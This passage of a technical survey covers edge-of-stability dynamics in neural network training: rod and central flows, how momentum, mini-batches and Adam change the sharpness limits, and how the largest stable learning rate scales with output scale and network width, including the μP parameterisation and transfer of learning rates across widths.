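*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) modelled two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026), which proposes a rival model, found that this version let the sharpness drift well past the threshold when the run started in the stable phase. Regis and Chewi attributed this to the rod's length, which included the steady movement along the valley as well as the oscillation across it.

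They corrected it by deriving the equations from the edge coupling. The midpoint m moves downhill on the coupling and the half-length δ, a vector from the midpoint to one end, moves uphill:

dm/dt = −η × (average of the gradients at the two ends)
dδ/dt = η × (half the difference of the gradients at the two ends) − 2δ

For a short rod, the right-hand side of the second equation is approximately (ηH − 2)δ, where H is the Hessian. The rod therefore lengthens along directions where the curvature is above 2/η and shortens along the others. The average gradient in the first equation includes a part that pushes towards lower sharpness.

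The rod flow averages over the fast jumps and keeps the cycles of the intermediate scale, while the central flow averages over both. Regis and Chewi tested this relation on a network with two eigenvalues at the threshold. The rod points in one direction at any moment but swings between the two sharp directions. Averaged over 250 steps, its oscillation matrix nearly equalled the Σ of the central flow. The distance between the two matrices, on a scale where values near one mean they are very different, was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 for the 250-step average.

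The corrected rod flow followed gradient descent through the start of the edge of stability, as long as the rod was kept from becoming shorter than the rounding noise. It was three to four times closer to gradient descent than the next-best model on the fully connected and convolutional networks, but the central flow was slightly better on the vision transformer. The rod flow's extra detail is useful for studying the cycles, but the central flow is simpler and almost as good for the long-term path.

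### Which examples the network learns at the edge

The push towards lower sharpness also changes what the network learns. On average, it adds −η(A/B)∇S to each ordinary gradient step. The added term lowers the loss on a group of examples if the gradient of their loss has a positive inner product with ∇S, and raises it if the inner product is negative.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, measured the effect by splitting training runs in two. They trained a fully connected network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent, squared error and η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200, one copy of the network continued at the same learning rate and the other at half that rate. Halving the rate raised the second copy's threshold to 400 and took it out of the edge of stability.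 They compared the copies at equal values of η times the number of steps, to account for the second copy's smaller learning rate.

They tracked four groups of 50 images, and the copies differed in which groups they learned faster:

| Group | Copy in which its loss fell faster |
|---|---|
| Typical images of their category | halved rate |
| Images that resemble both categories | halved rate |
| Correctly labelled images shifted far away from the other category | edge of stability |
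| Typical images with the wrong label | edge of stability |

Two further experiments examined why the shifted images gained. The gradients of these images were strongly aligned with the sharpest direction. Moving each image the same distance in a random direction instead made the alignment collapse and largely removed the advantage. The second experiment used cross-entropy, under which the gradient of a confidently classified example fades. The shifted images lost their advantage, and only the mislabelled images, whose gradients persisted, still gained from the edge of stability.

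The experiments support the selective effect better than the formula, because the formula contains the gradient of the sharpness, ∇S, while Kwag and colleagues measured how well each group's gradient lined up with the sharpest direction, u. They derive a link between the two under the approximation that one direction dominates. The trade-off also appeared with other architectures, optimisers and pairs of categories, but it weakened as the number of categories grew.

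Which images gain depends on the data. With cats and dogs, the images that resembled both categories were the farthest from their category's average and benefited most. There, the copy at the edge of stability also resisted deliberately altered test images better. Shifting the outlying images much farther made them benefit most instead, and the other copy then resisted better. The robustness results come from a single random initialisation.

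## How does the bound change with momentum, mini-batches and adaptive optimisers?

Full-batch momentum changes the limit on the sharpness by a constant factor, and small batches lower it by an amount that depends on the data. For Adam, the limit applies to a rescaled sharpness. When the output scale α is large, the largest stable learning rate still falls as 1/α² with momentum or mini-batches, but as 1/α with Adam.

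### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. Its most common form, heavy-ball momentum, keeps a running sum v of past gradients:

v ← βv + ∇L(θ)
θ ← θ − ηv

Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, let x_t be the error after t steps. The gradient is λx_t and the previous step was x_t − x_{t−1}, so

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηλx_t + β(x_t − x_{t−1})

The solutions are combinations of powers zᵗ, where z solves

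z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0

The error dies out if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is β, so if they are complex, each has size √β and the error shrinks. If they are real, they have the same sign, and the error can grow only if one of them passes 1 or −1. At z = 1 the left-hand side is ηλ, which is always positive, so no root crosses there. At z = −1 it is 2 + 2β − ηλ, which is positive only if

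λ < (2 + 2β)/η

With the usual β = 0.9, heavy ball is stable up to a sharpness of 3.8/η, nearly twice the limit for plain gradient descent. In the valley with eigenvalues 20 and 1, the largest stable learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

Momentum raises the limit because it damps oscillation. When the parameters jump back and forth across a valley, successive gradients have opposite signs and partly cancel in momentum's running sum, which shrinks each step by a factor of 1 + β. Along the valley floor, the gradients point the same way and add up, so the steps become 1/(1 − β) times as long, or ten times at β = 0.9.

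Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the previous step would carry the parameters, θ − βηv. The same calculation gives

λ < (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β))

which is 1.36/η at β = 0.9. This is below the limit for plain gradient descent, so Nesterov momentum needs a smaller learning rate for the same sharpness.

Cohen and colleagues tested both limits with full-batch training at η = 0.01 and several values of β. In each run, the sharpness rose to the limit for that optimiser and levelled off there. At β = 0.9, the limits are 380 for heavy ball and 136 for Nesterov, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent.

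The output scale α changes the sharpness but not the momentum factor. At large α, the largest stable learning rate therefore falls as 1/α² for both kinds of momentum, and at small α it follows the same depth-dependent law as before.

Momentum should also make very small output scales easier to train. On the long plateau in the chain of L equal weights, heavy ball with β = 0.9 takes steps ten times as long, so the smallest useful learning rate falls tenfold while the largest stable one rises 1.9-fold. The ratio between the two therefore grows 19-fold, and with five layers the smallest trainable α drops by a factor of 19^(5/3), or about 135. This is a calculation for the chain, and real networks may gain less.

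### The optimiser as a filter

Heavy ball and Nesterov are two of many ways to combine past gradients. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, derived one formula for every optimiser that steps along a fixed weighted sum of them,

q₀g_t + q₁g_{t−1} + q₂g_{t−2} + …

They borrow a tool from signal processing and collect the weights into a single function:

Q(z) = q₀ + q₁/z + q₂/z² + …

Substituting powers zᵗ for the error, as above, gives

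z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0

The limit on the sharpness is the smallest λ at which a root reaches size 1. If the root does so at z = −1, where the parameters swing back and forth at every step, the limit is

λ < 2/(ηQ(−1))

Q(1) is the factor by which the optimiser amplifies a constant gradient, and Q(−1) is the factor for a gradient that changes sign at every step. At β = 0.9 these are:

| Optimiser | Q(1) | Q(−1) | Limit on the sharpness |
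|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1 | 2/η |
| Heavy ball | 10 | 0.53 | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov | 10 | 1.47 | 1.36/η |
| Heavy ball with gradients multiplied by 1 − β | 1 | 0.053 | 38/η |

As the last two columns show, a learning rate means little without the exact form of the update. Some software multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, which makes the limit ten times higher when β = 0.9.

More elaborate filters can become unstable at other values of z. One of the ten optimisers compared by Lee and Lee becomes unstable at a z with an angle of 30 degrees, so its oscillation repeats every 12 steps. The sharpness at high learning rates followed the filter formula for all ten optimisers.

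The fit was worse in *The Road Taken*, where Lee and Lee trained a five-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimisers at five learning rates each. They divided the measured sharpness (rescaled for adaptive methods) by its predicted limit. The median ratio over all runs was 0.95 for heavy ball and 0.96 for Adam, close to the expected 1. For plain gradient descent, the ratio rose from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. It reached 2.65 for a filter with two kinds of memory and 21 for AdaGrad, an older adaptive method that divides each step by the accumulated size of all past gradients.

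Lee and Lee attribute the excess to the direction of the steps. The limit applies when the optimiser keeps moving along the sharpest direction, but an actual step mixes many directions, many of them flatter. They propose instead measuring the curvature along the step itself, using the ratio of the loss that curvature adds during a step to the fall in loss that the slope alone would produce. The median of this ratio stayed near or below 1 for every optimiser they tested.

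That agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the ratio is exactly 1 when a step leaves the loss unchanged. Any run that oscillates strongly while its loss falls slowly must therefore have a ratio close to 1. The ratio is useful for diagnosing a run in progress, but predicting a limit from the learning rate requires the original formula.

### Mini-batches

In a linear model trained with squared error on random batches of b fresh examples, the limit on the learning rate depends on every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Let c_k be the expected squared error along eigenvector k. One step multiplies c_k by (1 − ηλ_k)², as with the full gradient, and the randomness of the batch adds about η²λ_k(Σλ_jc_j)/b. At the limit, these two effects leave every c_k unchanged. Solving for c_k and summing gives

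b = Σ ηλ_k/(2 − ηλ_k)

Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) apply this criterion to problems with many dimensions in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*. If b is large, the equation holds only when ηλ_max is close to 2, which is the usual bound. If b is small, the solution for η is approximately 2b divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Suppose one eigenvalue is 20 and a thousand are 0.1, for a total of 120. The full-batch limit is 0.1, and the formula gives about 0.099 for batches of 100, 0.085 for batches of 10 and 0.016 for single examples. The thousand directions that are almost flat on average together reduce the single-example limit sixfold, because each example has a different steep direction. Multiplying the output by α multiplies every eigenvalue by α², so the limit falls as 1/α² for any fixed batch size.

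Real networks need a measure that does not rely on a linear model. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a mini-batch, and E averages over batches. It is the typical curvature that a batch's own gradient step encounters on that batch's loss. On a quadratic loss, such a step changes the batch loss by

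−η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_B g_B

so it lowers the batch loss on average only if the batch sharpness is below 2/η. In the example above, the batch sharpness of single examples is about 120, although the sharpness is only 20. Andreyev and Beneventano proved that on a quadratic loss, a batch sharpness above 2/η is enough to make training unstable.

They then trained fully connected networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with different batch sizes and learning rates. The batch sharpness rose during training and levelled off around 2/η in every case. The full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, which decreased with batch size. At η = 1/200, for example, it stayed below the threshold of 400. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, with 32,000 images, and on photographs of house numbers.

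Mini-batch training always oscillates because the gradient is noisy, so an oscillating loss does not show that a run has reached a stability limit. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished oscillations caused by noise from those caused by instability by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size in the middle of a run. If they did this before the batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the oscillations grew a little and settled. If they did it afterwards, the loss spiked and then the curvature dropped (a catapult). Catapults also occurred without any intervention when several unusually sharp batches came in a row.

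At large α, the main part of each mini-batch Hessian is proportional to α². The length of the gradient cancels out of the ratio that defines batch sharpness, so batch sharpness should also grow as α². Atanasov and colleagues trained with mini-batches, so their learning-rate maps directly support the inverse-square rule.

### Why the full-batch sharpness settles lower

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* explains the gap between the full-batch sharpness and 2/η with the feedback that limits sharpness in full-batch training. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction, y the sharpness minus 2/η, and σ² the variance of the gradient noise along that direction. The noise adds to the oscillation at every step:

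E[new x²] = (1 + ηy)² E[x²] + η²σ²

As in full-batch training, the sharpness stops changing on average when E[x²] equals 2A/B, where A again measures progressive sharpening and B the strength of the feedback. For x² to stay at that size despite the added noise, the factor (1 + ηy)² has to be less than 1, so y must be negative. Solving for small y gives a sharpness of about

2/η − ηBσ²/(4A)

Mini-batch noise helps limit the sharpness, as instability does in full-batch training, so the sharpness can settle below the threshold. With η = 0.1, A = 1, B = 200 and σ² = 0.2, it settles at 19, compared with a threshold of 20. Doubling the batch size halves σ² and therefore the gap. Experiments on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks agreed with the predicted gaps.

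The derivation treats x and y as statistically independent and σ² as constant. It leaves out the variation of curvature from batch to batch, which accounts for the whole mini-batch effect in the linear model. This omission matters at large α, where the network is nearly linear, because a linear model trained on small batches has a much lower learning-rate limit than one trained on the full batch. If η is proportional to 1/α², the formula instead predicts that the gap shrinks relative to 2/η as 1/α, so the limit should approach the full-batch one.

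### Momentum with small batches

Momentum raises the limit for full batches because successive gradients alternate in sign and cancel. Gradients from small random batches alternate less reliably. The noise in each one stays in the running sum for many steps and eventually moves the parameters by η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β) times its size. At β = 0.9, heavy ball therefore responds to noise like plain gradient descent with a learning rate ten times higher.

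Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found both effects in one set of experiments. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks with squared error, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness again rose and levelled off, but the plateau depended on the batch size:

| Batches | Plateau with heavy ball | Value at η = 0.005, β = 0.9 |
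|---|---|---|
| Small (16 images or fewer) | 2(1 − β)/η | 40 |
| Large | 2(1 + β)/η | 760 |

Without momentum, the plateau would be 400 for every batch size. A broad transition between the two extremes includes much of the usual practice on CIFAR-10. Nesterov momentum has the same small-batch plateau and its own full-batch limit for large batches. In one comparison, it reached the large-batch regime at a batch size almost ten times smaller than heavy ball did.

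To test the idea of an effective learning rate, Andreyev and colleagues compared heavy ball at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 with plain mini-batch training at η = 0.01, both with batches of four. The full-batch sharpness settled at about the same level in both runs, but they followed different paths through parameter space, so they were equivalent in their stability limit but not in the solution they reached. The interventions from the earlier study also worked. In the small-batch regime, raising η or β or reducing the batch size triggered catapults.

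Without momentum, training on a quadratic problem is provably unstable when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η. Andreyev and colleagues have no such theorem for heavy ball, where they treat batch sharpness as an indicator. Their linear analysis does give the effective rate η/(1 − β) when noise dominates.

The effect of momentum on the learning rate therefore depends on the batch size. Increasing β from 0.9 to 0.99 calls for a tenfold cut in η when batches are small, but raises the heavy-ball limit by about 5 percent when they are large. Scaling the output by α multiplies the batch sharpness by about α² whatever the value of β.

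### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adaptive optimisers give each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε)

Adam's usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSProp is Adam with β₁ = 0. In both methods, parameters with consistently larger gradients get smaller step sizes.

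Dividing by √v + ε also rescales the curvature. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the values of √v + ε. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹H. If v changes slowly enough to treat D as fixed, Adam is heavy ball on rescaled parameters, with each gradient multiplied by 1 − β₁. The last row of the filter table covers this case, and the limit on the preconditioned sharpness is

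(2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

At β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η, or 38,000 for a learning rate of 0.001. For RMSProp it is 2/η.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that in full-batch training the preconditioned sharpness typically levels off at this value, which is 38/η for Adam. The raw sharpness can keep rising, because a larger v can compensate for higher curvature.

Fong and Yang (2026) showed in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that the preconditioned sharpness can also be the wrong quantity to measure. They trained a residual network with batch normalisation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.0003. The preconditioned sharpness could stay well above its limit, especially at β₁ = 0, without any sign of divergence. The curvature along the rescaled gradient, which they call active curvature, stayed close to the limit for most of training.

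The difference comes from parameters that receive almost no gradient. Their v decays towards zero, so dividing by √v + ε makes their rescaled curvature very large. That curvature raises the preconditioned sharpness but does not affect training, because the optimiser barely moves in those directions. Fong and Yang found the same behaviour in several other architectures, including the language model GPT-2 medium.

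### Why Adam oscillates instead of diverging

Unlike gradient descent, Adam does not diverge on a fixed quadratic when the learning rate is too high. Its oscillation makes the gradients larger, which increases v, the running average of squared gradients, and shortens the steps. When the steps are stable, the gradients shrink, v decays, and the steps lengthen again. The curvature rescaled by 1/√v therefore moves back towards the stability limit from either side.

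Fong and Yang proved this for quadratics that curve in a single direction. For RMSProp, they bounded the number of steps training can spend on either side of the limit. For Adam at the standard settings, they proved that training cannot stay below about 99.5 percent of the limit. Their result above the limit is weaker, because from some starting points the error shrinks at every step even though the frozen system is unstable. For general losses, their theory covers only β₁ = 0.

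The oscillation has a size that is easy to calculate for a single parameter with curvature λ. Suppose the error alternates between x and −x, and ε is negligible. The gradient alternates between λx and −λx, so √v is λx. The average m alternates too, but the successive gradients mostly cancel, which leaves λx/19 at β₁ = 0.9. Each step then has length η/19. It must equal 2x to reach the opposite side, so

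x = η/38

RMSProp has no momentum to cancel gradients of opposite sign, so its distance from the minimum is x = η/2, which does not depend on the curvature. Adam therefore ends up oscillating around the minimum at a distance set by the learning rate, and only a lower rate brings it closer.

In this cycle, RMSProp's effective step size, η/√v, is 2/λ, the largest stable learning rate of plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues showed with their central flow that this goes beyond quadratics. Their flow for RMSProp follows the average path of the parameters together with v, which includes the squared gradients that the oscillation produces. In the flow, the optimiser adjusts its step sizes to the local curvature, and the oscillation moves it towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take longer steps. The flow accurately predicted the smoothed loss of several practical networks.

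Regis and Chewi extended central flows to heavy ball, Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at every step. They tested the AdamW flow on a fully connected network at η = 0.00001. The preconditioned sharpness in the flow levelled off at the correct value, and the flow stayed closer to the real parameters than a smooth approximation that leaves out the oscillations did. These flows, like the earlier ones, describe full-batch training.

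### The output scale under adaptive methods

Multiplying the output by α scales both the gradients and √v by α for a given error, so D⁻¹ shrinks as 1/α. The main part of the Hessian grows as α². The preconditioned sharpness is therefore proportional to α, and the largest stable learning rate near the start of training falls as 1/α.

The length of Adam's steps leads to the same result. Adam's first steps move each parameter by about η regardless of gradient size, so scaling the output by α makes the prediction move about α times as far. At α = 100, a learning rate of 0.001 shifts the prediction about as far as 0.1 does at α = 1. Gradient descent has an additional factor of α because its steps also lengthen with α.

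The same argument applies at the end of training, when an oscillation of η/38 in a parameter becomes one of αη/38 in the prediction. With η = 0.001, the prediction error is 0.000026 at α = 1 and 0.0026 at α = 100. Dividing the learning rate by α keeps the error at its α = 1 value.

The power of α in Adam's bound changes if ε is not negligible. When the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam's denominator is almost constant, so Adam behaves like heavy ball with a learning rate of η/ε, and the largest stable learning rate again falls as 1/α². This is likely to happen at small output scales, because they shrink the gradients.

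Depth also changes the power of α in the bound. In the chain of L equal weights, let s be the slope of the prediction in each weight at the solution. Changing every weight by η changes the prediction by Lsη, so the largest stable η for Adam is roughly 1/(Ls). The slope s is proportional to α at large scales and to α^(1/L) at small ones, so Adam's limit falls as 1/α at large α and as α^(−1/L) at small α. Both exponents are half those for gradient descent. With five layers, cutting α from 1 to 0.01 raises the limit about 4.3-fold for Adam and 19-fold for gradient descent.

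Adam also shortens the long plateau at small α, because its steps do not become tiny when the gradients do. In the five-layer chain at α = 10⁻⁶, each weight must grow from 1 to about 16. Adam does this in roughly 150 steps or fewer at η = 0.1, whereas gradient descent did not train this chain within 1,000 steps at any stable learning rate.

Atanasov and colleagues also analyse Adam in an appendix, using their model with a single repeated weight. Their maps of trained networks cover only plain stochastic gradient descent, and they name other optimisers as future work. The exponents for Adam therefore rest on a calculation in that simple model, while a broad set of experiments supports those for gradient descent.

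Normalised gradient descent is a simpler method that isolates the effect of rescaling. It divides the whole gradient by its length, so every step has length η and the effective learning rate is η/‖g‖. Lavie and colleagues studied it in a linear model with random features. As the loss fell, the gradient shrank and the effective rate grew until it reached a stability limit. This limit was 2/λ_max with large batches in a wide enough model, and lower with small batches. Experiments with linearised residual networks on a large synthetic CIFAR set supported the predicted speed-up and its breakdown.

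If the output scale is α, the initial gradient is proportional to α, and the limit on the effective rate η/‖g‖ is proportional to 1/α². The largest η that is stable at the start is therefore proportional to 1/α. A smaller η only delays the effective rate from reaching its limit. Once it does, the effective rate is proportional to 1/α² regardless of η.

### Thresholds and powers of α

The table shows the power of the output scale α that the largest stable learning rate is proportional to when α is large. When α is small, in a chain of L layers, the exponent −2 becomes −2/L and −1 becomes −1/L.

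| Optimiser | Limited quantity and its threshold | Power of α | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | sharpness, 2/η | −2 | tested | tested |
| Heavy ball, full batch | sharpness, (2 + 2β)/η | −2 | tested | derived only |
| Nesterov, full batch | sharpness, (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | −2 | tested | derived only |
| Mini-batch gradient descent | batch sharpness, 2/η | −2 | tested | tested |
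| Heavy ball, small batches | batch sharpness, 2(1 − β)/η | −2 | tested | derived only |
| Heavy ball, large batches | batch sharpness, 2(1 + β)/η | −2 | tested | derived only |
| RMSProp | active curvature, 2/η | −1 | tested | derived only |
| Adam | preconditioned sharpness or active curvature, (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | −1 | tested | derived only |
| Normalised gradient descent, large batches | sharpness, 2‖g‖/η | −1 at the start | tested in linear models | derived only |

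## How does the admissible learning rate depend on the width of the network?

The effect of width on the largest stable learning rate depends on how the network is parameterized. With the default settings of most software, the limit falls as 1/n, where n is the number of units in each hidden layer. If the network divides its output by √n, the limit hardly depends on n. If it divides by n, the limit grows in proportion to n. The last two cases differ only in output scale, so the difference between their limits follows from the α² law.

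### Three set-ups of one network

The catapult network from earlier shows all three cases. With weights u into its n hidden units and v out of them, its output is f = α v·u, and the only entry of its tangent kernel is

λ = α²(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

Three common set-ups differ in α and in the initial size of the weights:

- The standard parameterisation has α = 1. The entries of u start with variance 1 and those of v with variance 1/n, which keeps the initial output about the same size at every width.
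- The tangent-kernel parameterisation has α = 1/√n, and all entries start with variance 1.
- The maximal-update parameterisation, often written μP, has α = 1/n, and all entries again start with variance 1.

A list of n entries with variance 1 has a squared length of about n, which gives the following values before training:

| Set-up | λ at the start | 2/λ for n = 100 | 2/λ for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
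| Standard | n + 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Tangent-kernel | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximal-update | 2/n | 100 | 10,000 |

The first two networks have the same range of outputs before training, but at n = 10,000 their largest stable learning rates differ by a factor of 5,000.

Training changes λ by an amount that also depends on the set-up. Gradient flow keeps (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)² − 4(v·u)² constant, so if v·u starts at zero and the target is 1, λ grows by a factor of √(1 + 1/n) in the tangent-kernel set-up. This is an increase of half a percent at n = 100 and almost nothing at n = 10,000. In the maximal-update set-up, λ grows by a factor of √2 at every width, so the limit at the solution is about 0.71n. If η is written as η₀n, the limit on η₀ is about 0.71 at every width.

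The estimate 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the start of training, is most reliable for wide networks. Kalra and Barkeshli compared two convolutional networks trained with squared error. The loss first rose at a learning rate of about 2.8/λ in a five-layer network of width 512, but only at about 37/λ in a ten-layer network of width 128.

### When a constant is only a change of units

The gap between the first two rows of the table comes from where the factor 1/√n sits. Suppose a layer uses the weights gW, where g is a fixed multiplier and gradient descent trains W. The slope of the loss in W is g times its slope in gW, and a change in W moves gW by g times as much. One step therefore changes gW by ηg² times the slope. Training depends only on the initial size of gW and on ηg², so the following changes together leave every prediction at every step as it was:

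- divide the multiplier g by c;
- multiply the initial size of W by c;
- multiply the learning rate of W by c².

For example, a multiplier of 1 with a weight of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1 gives the same training as a multiplier of 0.1 with a weight of 20 and a learning rate of 10. The equivalence also holds with momentum and mini-batches. With Adam, the learning rate has to change by a factor of c instead of c², because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient.

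Moving the tangent-kernel network's factor of 1/√n into v gives v an initial variance of 1/n, as in the standard network. It also divides the learning rate of v by n and leaves the learning rate of u unchanged. A tangent-kernel network with η = 1 and n = 10,000 is therefore equivalent to a standard network with a learning rate of 1 for u and 0.0001 for v. If a standard network uses a single learning rate, that rate must be low enough for v, so u trains thousands of times more slowly than it could.

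An output multiplier in a network's code therefore doesn't prove that its output scale has changed. Dividing the output by 10 has no effect if the last layer's initial weights are also made 10 times larger and its learning rate 100 times larger. Comparing the scales of two networks requires comparing the initial size of gW and the value of ηg² in every layer.

Karkada shows that dividing the output of a tangent-kernel network by γ and setting the shared learning rate η to γ² is equivalent to keeping η = 1, making all initial weights γ times smaller, and making every multiplier except the last γ times larger. With γ = √n, this gives the maximal-update set-up.

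The same rule connects the standard and maximal-update set-ups in deeper networks. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes the maximal-update set-up without multipliers. For plain gradient descent, the output weights start with variance 1/n², and the learning rates are ηn for the first layer, η for the hidden layers and η/n for the last. Multiplying this network's output by √n gives output weights with variance 1/n and a learning rate of η, as in the standard set-up. A standard network is therefore a maximal-update network with an output scale of √n, except that its first layer's learning rate is n times smaller.

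Replacing n with n/n₀ in these formulas makes the two set-ups identical at a chosen base width n₀. They differ only in how the settings change with width, so distinguishing them requires experiments at more than one width.

### Transferring a learning rate from small networks to large ones

The maximal-update set-up became popular because it could reduce the compute needed to tune large networks. If the best learning rate does not depend on width, researchers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

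*Tensor Programs V* tested this on fully connected networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. When the width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate in the standard set-up fell about tenfold, and the widest network performed very poorly at the best rate for the narrowest. In the maximal-update set-up, the best rate stayed the same. *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) found the same difference between the two set-ups for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

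The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* was a language model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Its settings came from a search on a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256. The search used 7 percent of the computation of the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a run with previously published settings. The two runs also differed in attention mechanism and numerical precision, so the settings may not explain the whole gap. The large model often diverged until the switch to 32-bit numbers.

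In another experiment, more directly about stability, the team used the unit conversion in reverse and gave a transformer of width 256 the multipliers and learning rates that would make it behave like a much wider standard model. The narrow model became unstable at the same learning rates as the wide one. The method also reproduced a divergence seen in a model of width 8,192, which the team traced to growing attention scores. These results support the idea that much of the instability of wide standard models comes from their parameterisation rather than their size.

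### Does the sharpness stay the same across widths?

In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) asked whether curvature explains why a learning rate transfers across widths. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at several widths n with learning rate η = η₀γ², where γ is √n in the maximal-update set-up and 1 in the tangent-kernel set-up. They tracked γ² times the sharpness, which has a stability threshold of 2/η₀ at every width.

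In the maximal-update set-up, the sharpness curves for different widths almost coincided throughout training and levelled off near 2/η₀. The loss curves separated because wider networks fitted the data faster. In the tangent-kernel set-up, the sharpness rose less during training in wider networks, much as λ does in the two-layer example, and the best learning rate did not transfer between widths.

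The sharpness curves agree across widths partly because self-stabilisation holds the sharpness near 2/η₀ at any width once it reaches the edge of stability. Better evidence comes from residual networks of different depths, whose sharpness curves agreed even though they stayed below this threshold, and from a derivation for two-layer linear networks. In that derivation, the maximal-update equations for the normalised weights do not contain the width n, so width affects only the starting values, and that effect shrinks as 1/√n.

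With cross-entropy, however, the point late in training when the sharpness starts to fall depended on width, and the best learning rate shifted slightly. In residual networks with several layers per block, the sharpness did not match across depths, and the learning rate did not transfer. Noci and colleagues also acknowledge that factors other than sharpness may affect the best rate.

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) measured the final sharpness at many learning rates η. In the maximal-update set-up, the sharpness was constant at low rates, fell along 2/η at higher ones and was similar across widths. In the tangent-kernel set-up, with widths of 200, 400 and 600, it was also constant at first and then fell, but not along 2/η. These widths span only a threefold range, so this is a fairly weak test of the effect of width.

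### Why standard networks tolerate higher rates than 1/n

The tenfold drop in *Tensor Programs V* is smaller than the 1/n limit suggests for a 32-fold increase in width. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, traced this kind of discrepancy to the loss function.

Haas and colleagues first ruled out two other explanations. One was the catapult: in a standard two-layer linear network, λ is about n, so the upper end of the catapult range, 4/λ, also falls as 1/n, which their simulations confirmed. The other, which Everett and co-authors proposed in 2024, was that weight updates in real networks line up with their inputs less well than the theory assumes. When Haas and colleagues measured this alignment in transformers, it hardly depended on width, even after 2,000 batches.

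Their own explanation follows from the first step of gradient descent in a standard network:

- Each output is a sum over n hidden units, and every output weight moves in a direction that changes the output the same way. The output therefore changes by about ηn.
- A unit in a hidden layer affects the output through weights of size 1/√n, so its gradient is √n times smaller. Its input changes by about η√n.

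With n = 4,096 and η = 0.01, one step changes the output by about 41 and the input to each hidden unit by about 0.6. Under squared error, the next step is far larger and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, whose slope is bounded, the logits become very large, but the hidden layers remain stable as long as η√n stays moderate. The largest stable learning rate is therefore proportional to 1/√n, so a 16-fold increase in width requires reducing the learning rate fourfold instead of 16-fold.

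The equivalence between multipliers and learning rates gives the same exponents. A standard network of width n has an output scale of α = √n relative to a maximal-update one. For large α, the highest workable learning rate falls as 1/α² under squared error and as 1/α under cross-entropy, so in a standard network it falls as 1/n and 1/√n, respectively.

Experiments by Haas and colleagues support this. In eight-layer fully connected networks of width n trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the largest workable learning rate fell as about 1/n under squared error and 1/√n under cross-entropy. The best rate was often close to the largest workable one. For language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest workable rate also fell as 1/√n with plain stochastic gradient descent. Two-layer networks have no weights between hidden layers, and under cross-entropy their largest workable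 rate hardly changed with width.

In these experiments, a run counts as stable if it does not break down, which is a looser condition than η < 2/λ_max. Under cross-entropy, the initial sharpness of a standard network still grows in proportion to n, so the bound 2/λ_max falls as 1/n. The proof also assumes that the number of steps stays fixed as the width goes to infinity.

Lower learning rates weaken feature learning. In a very wide standard network, a rate proportional to 1/n makes training lazy under either loss. With a rate proportional to 1/√n, the hidden layers keep learning features, but the first layer learns less and less as the width grows.

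The largest workable learning rate does not always predict the best one. Haas and colleagues also combined standard initial weights with the maximal-update learning rates for each layer. On image data, the largest workable rate stayed constant as the width grew, but the best rate fell.

### Adam and normalised transformers

Adam changes each weight by about η per step, so the changes in n weights add up to about ηn at each hidden unit. The maximal-update set-up therefore divides Adam's learning rate by n in the hidden layers. Haas and colleagues found roughly this scaling in deep fully connected networks, but in transformers the best rate fell only as about 1/√n. When they removed the trainable parameters of the normalisation layers, the scaling moved towards 1/n. The transformer results come from a single run per setting.

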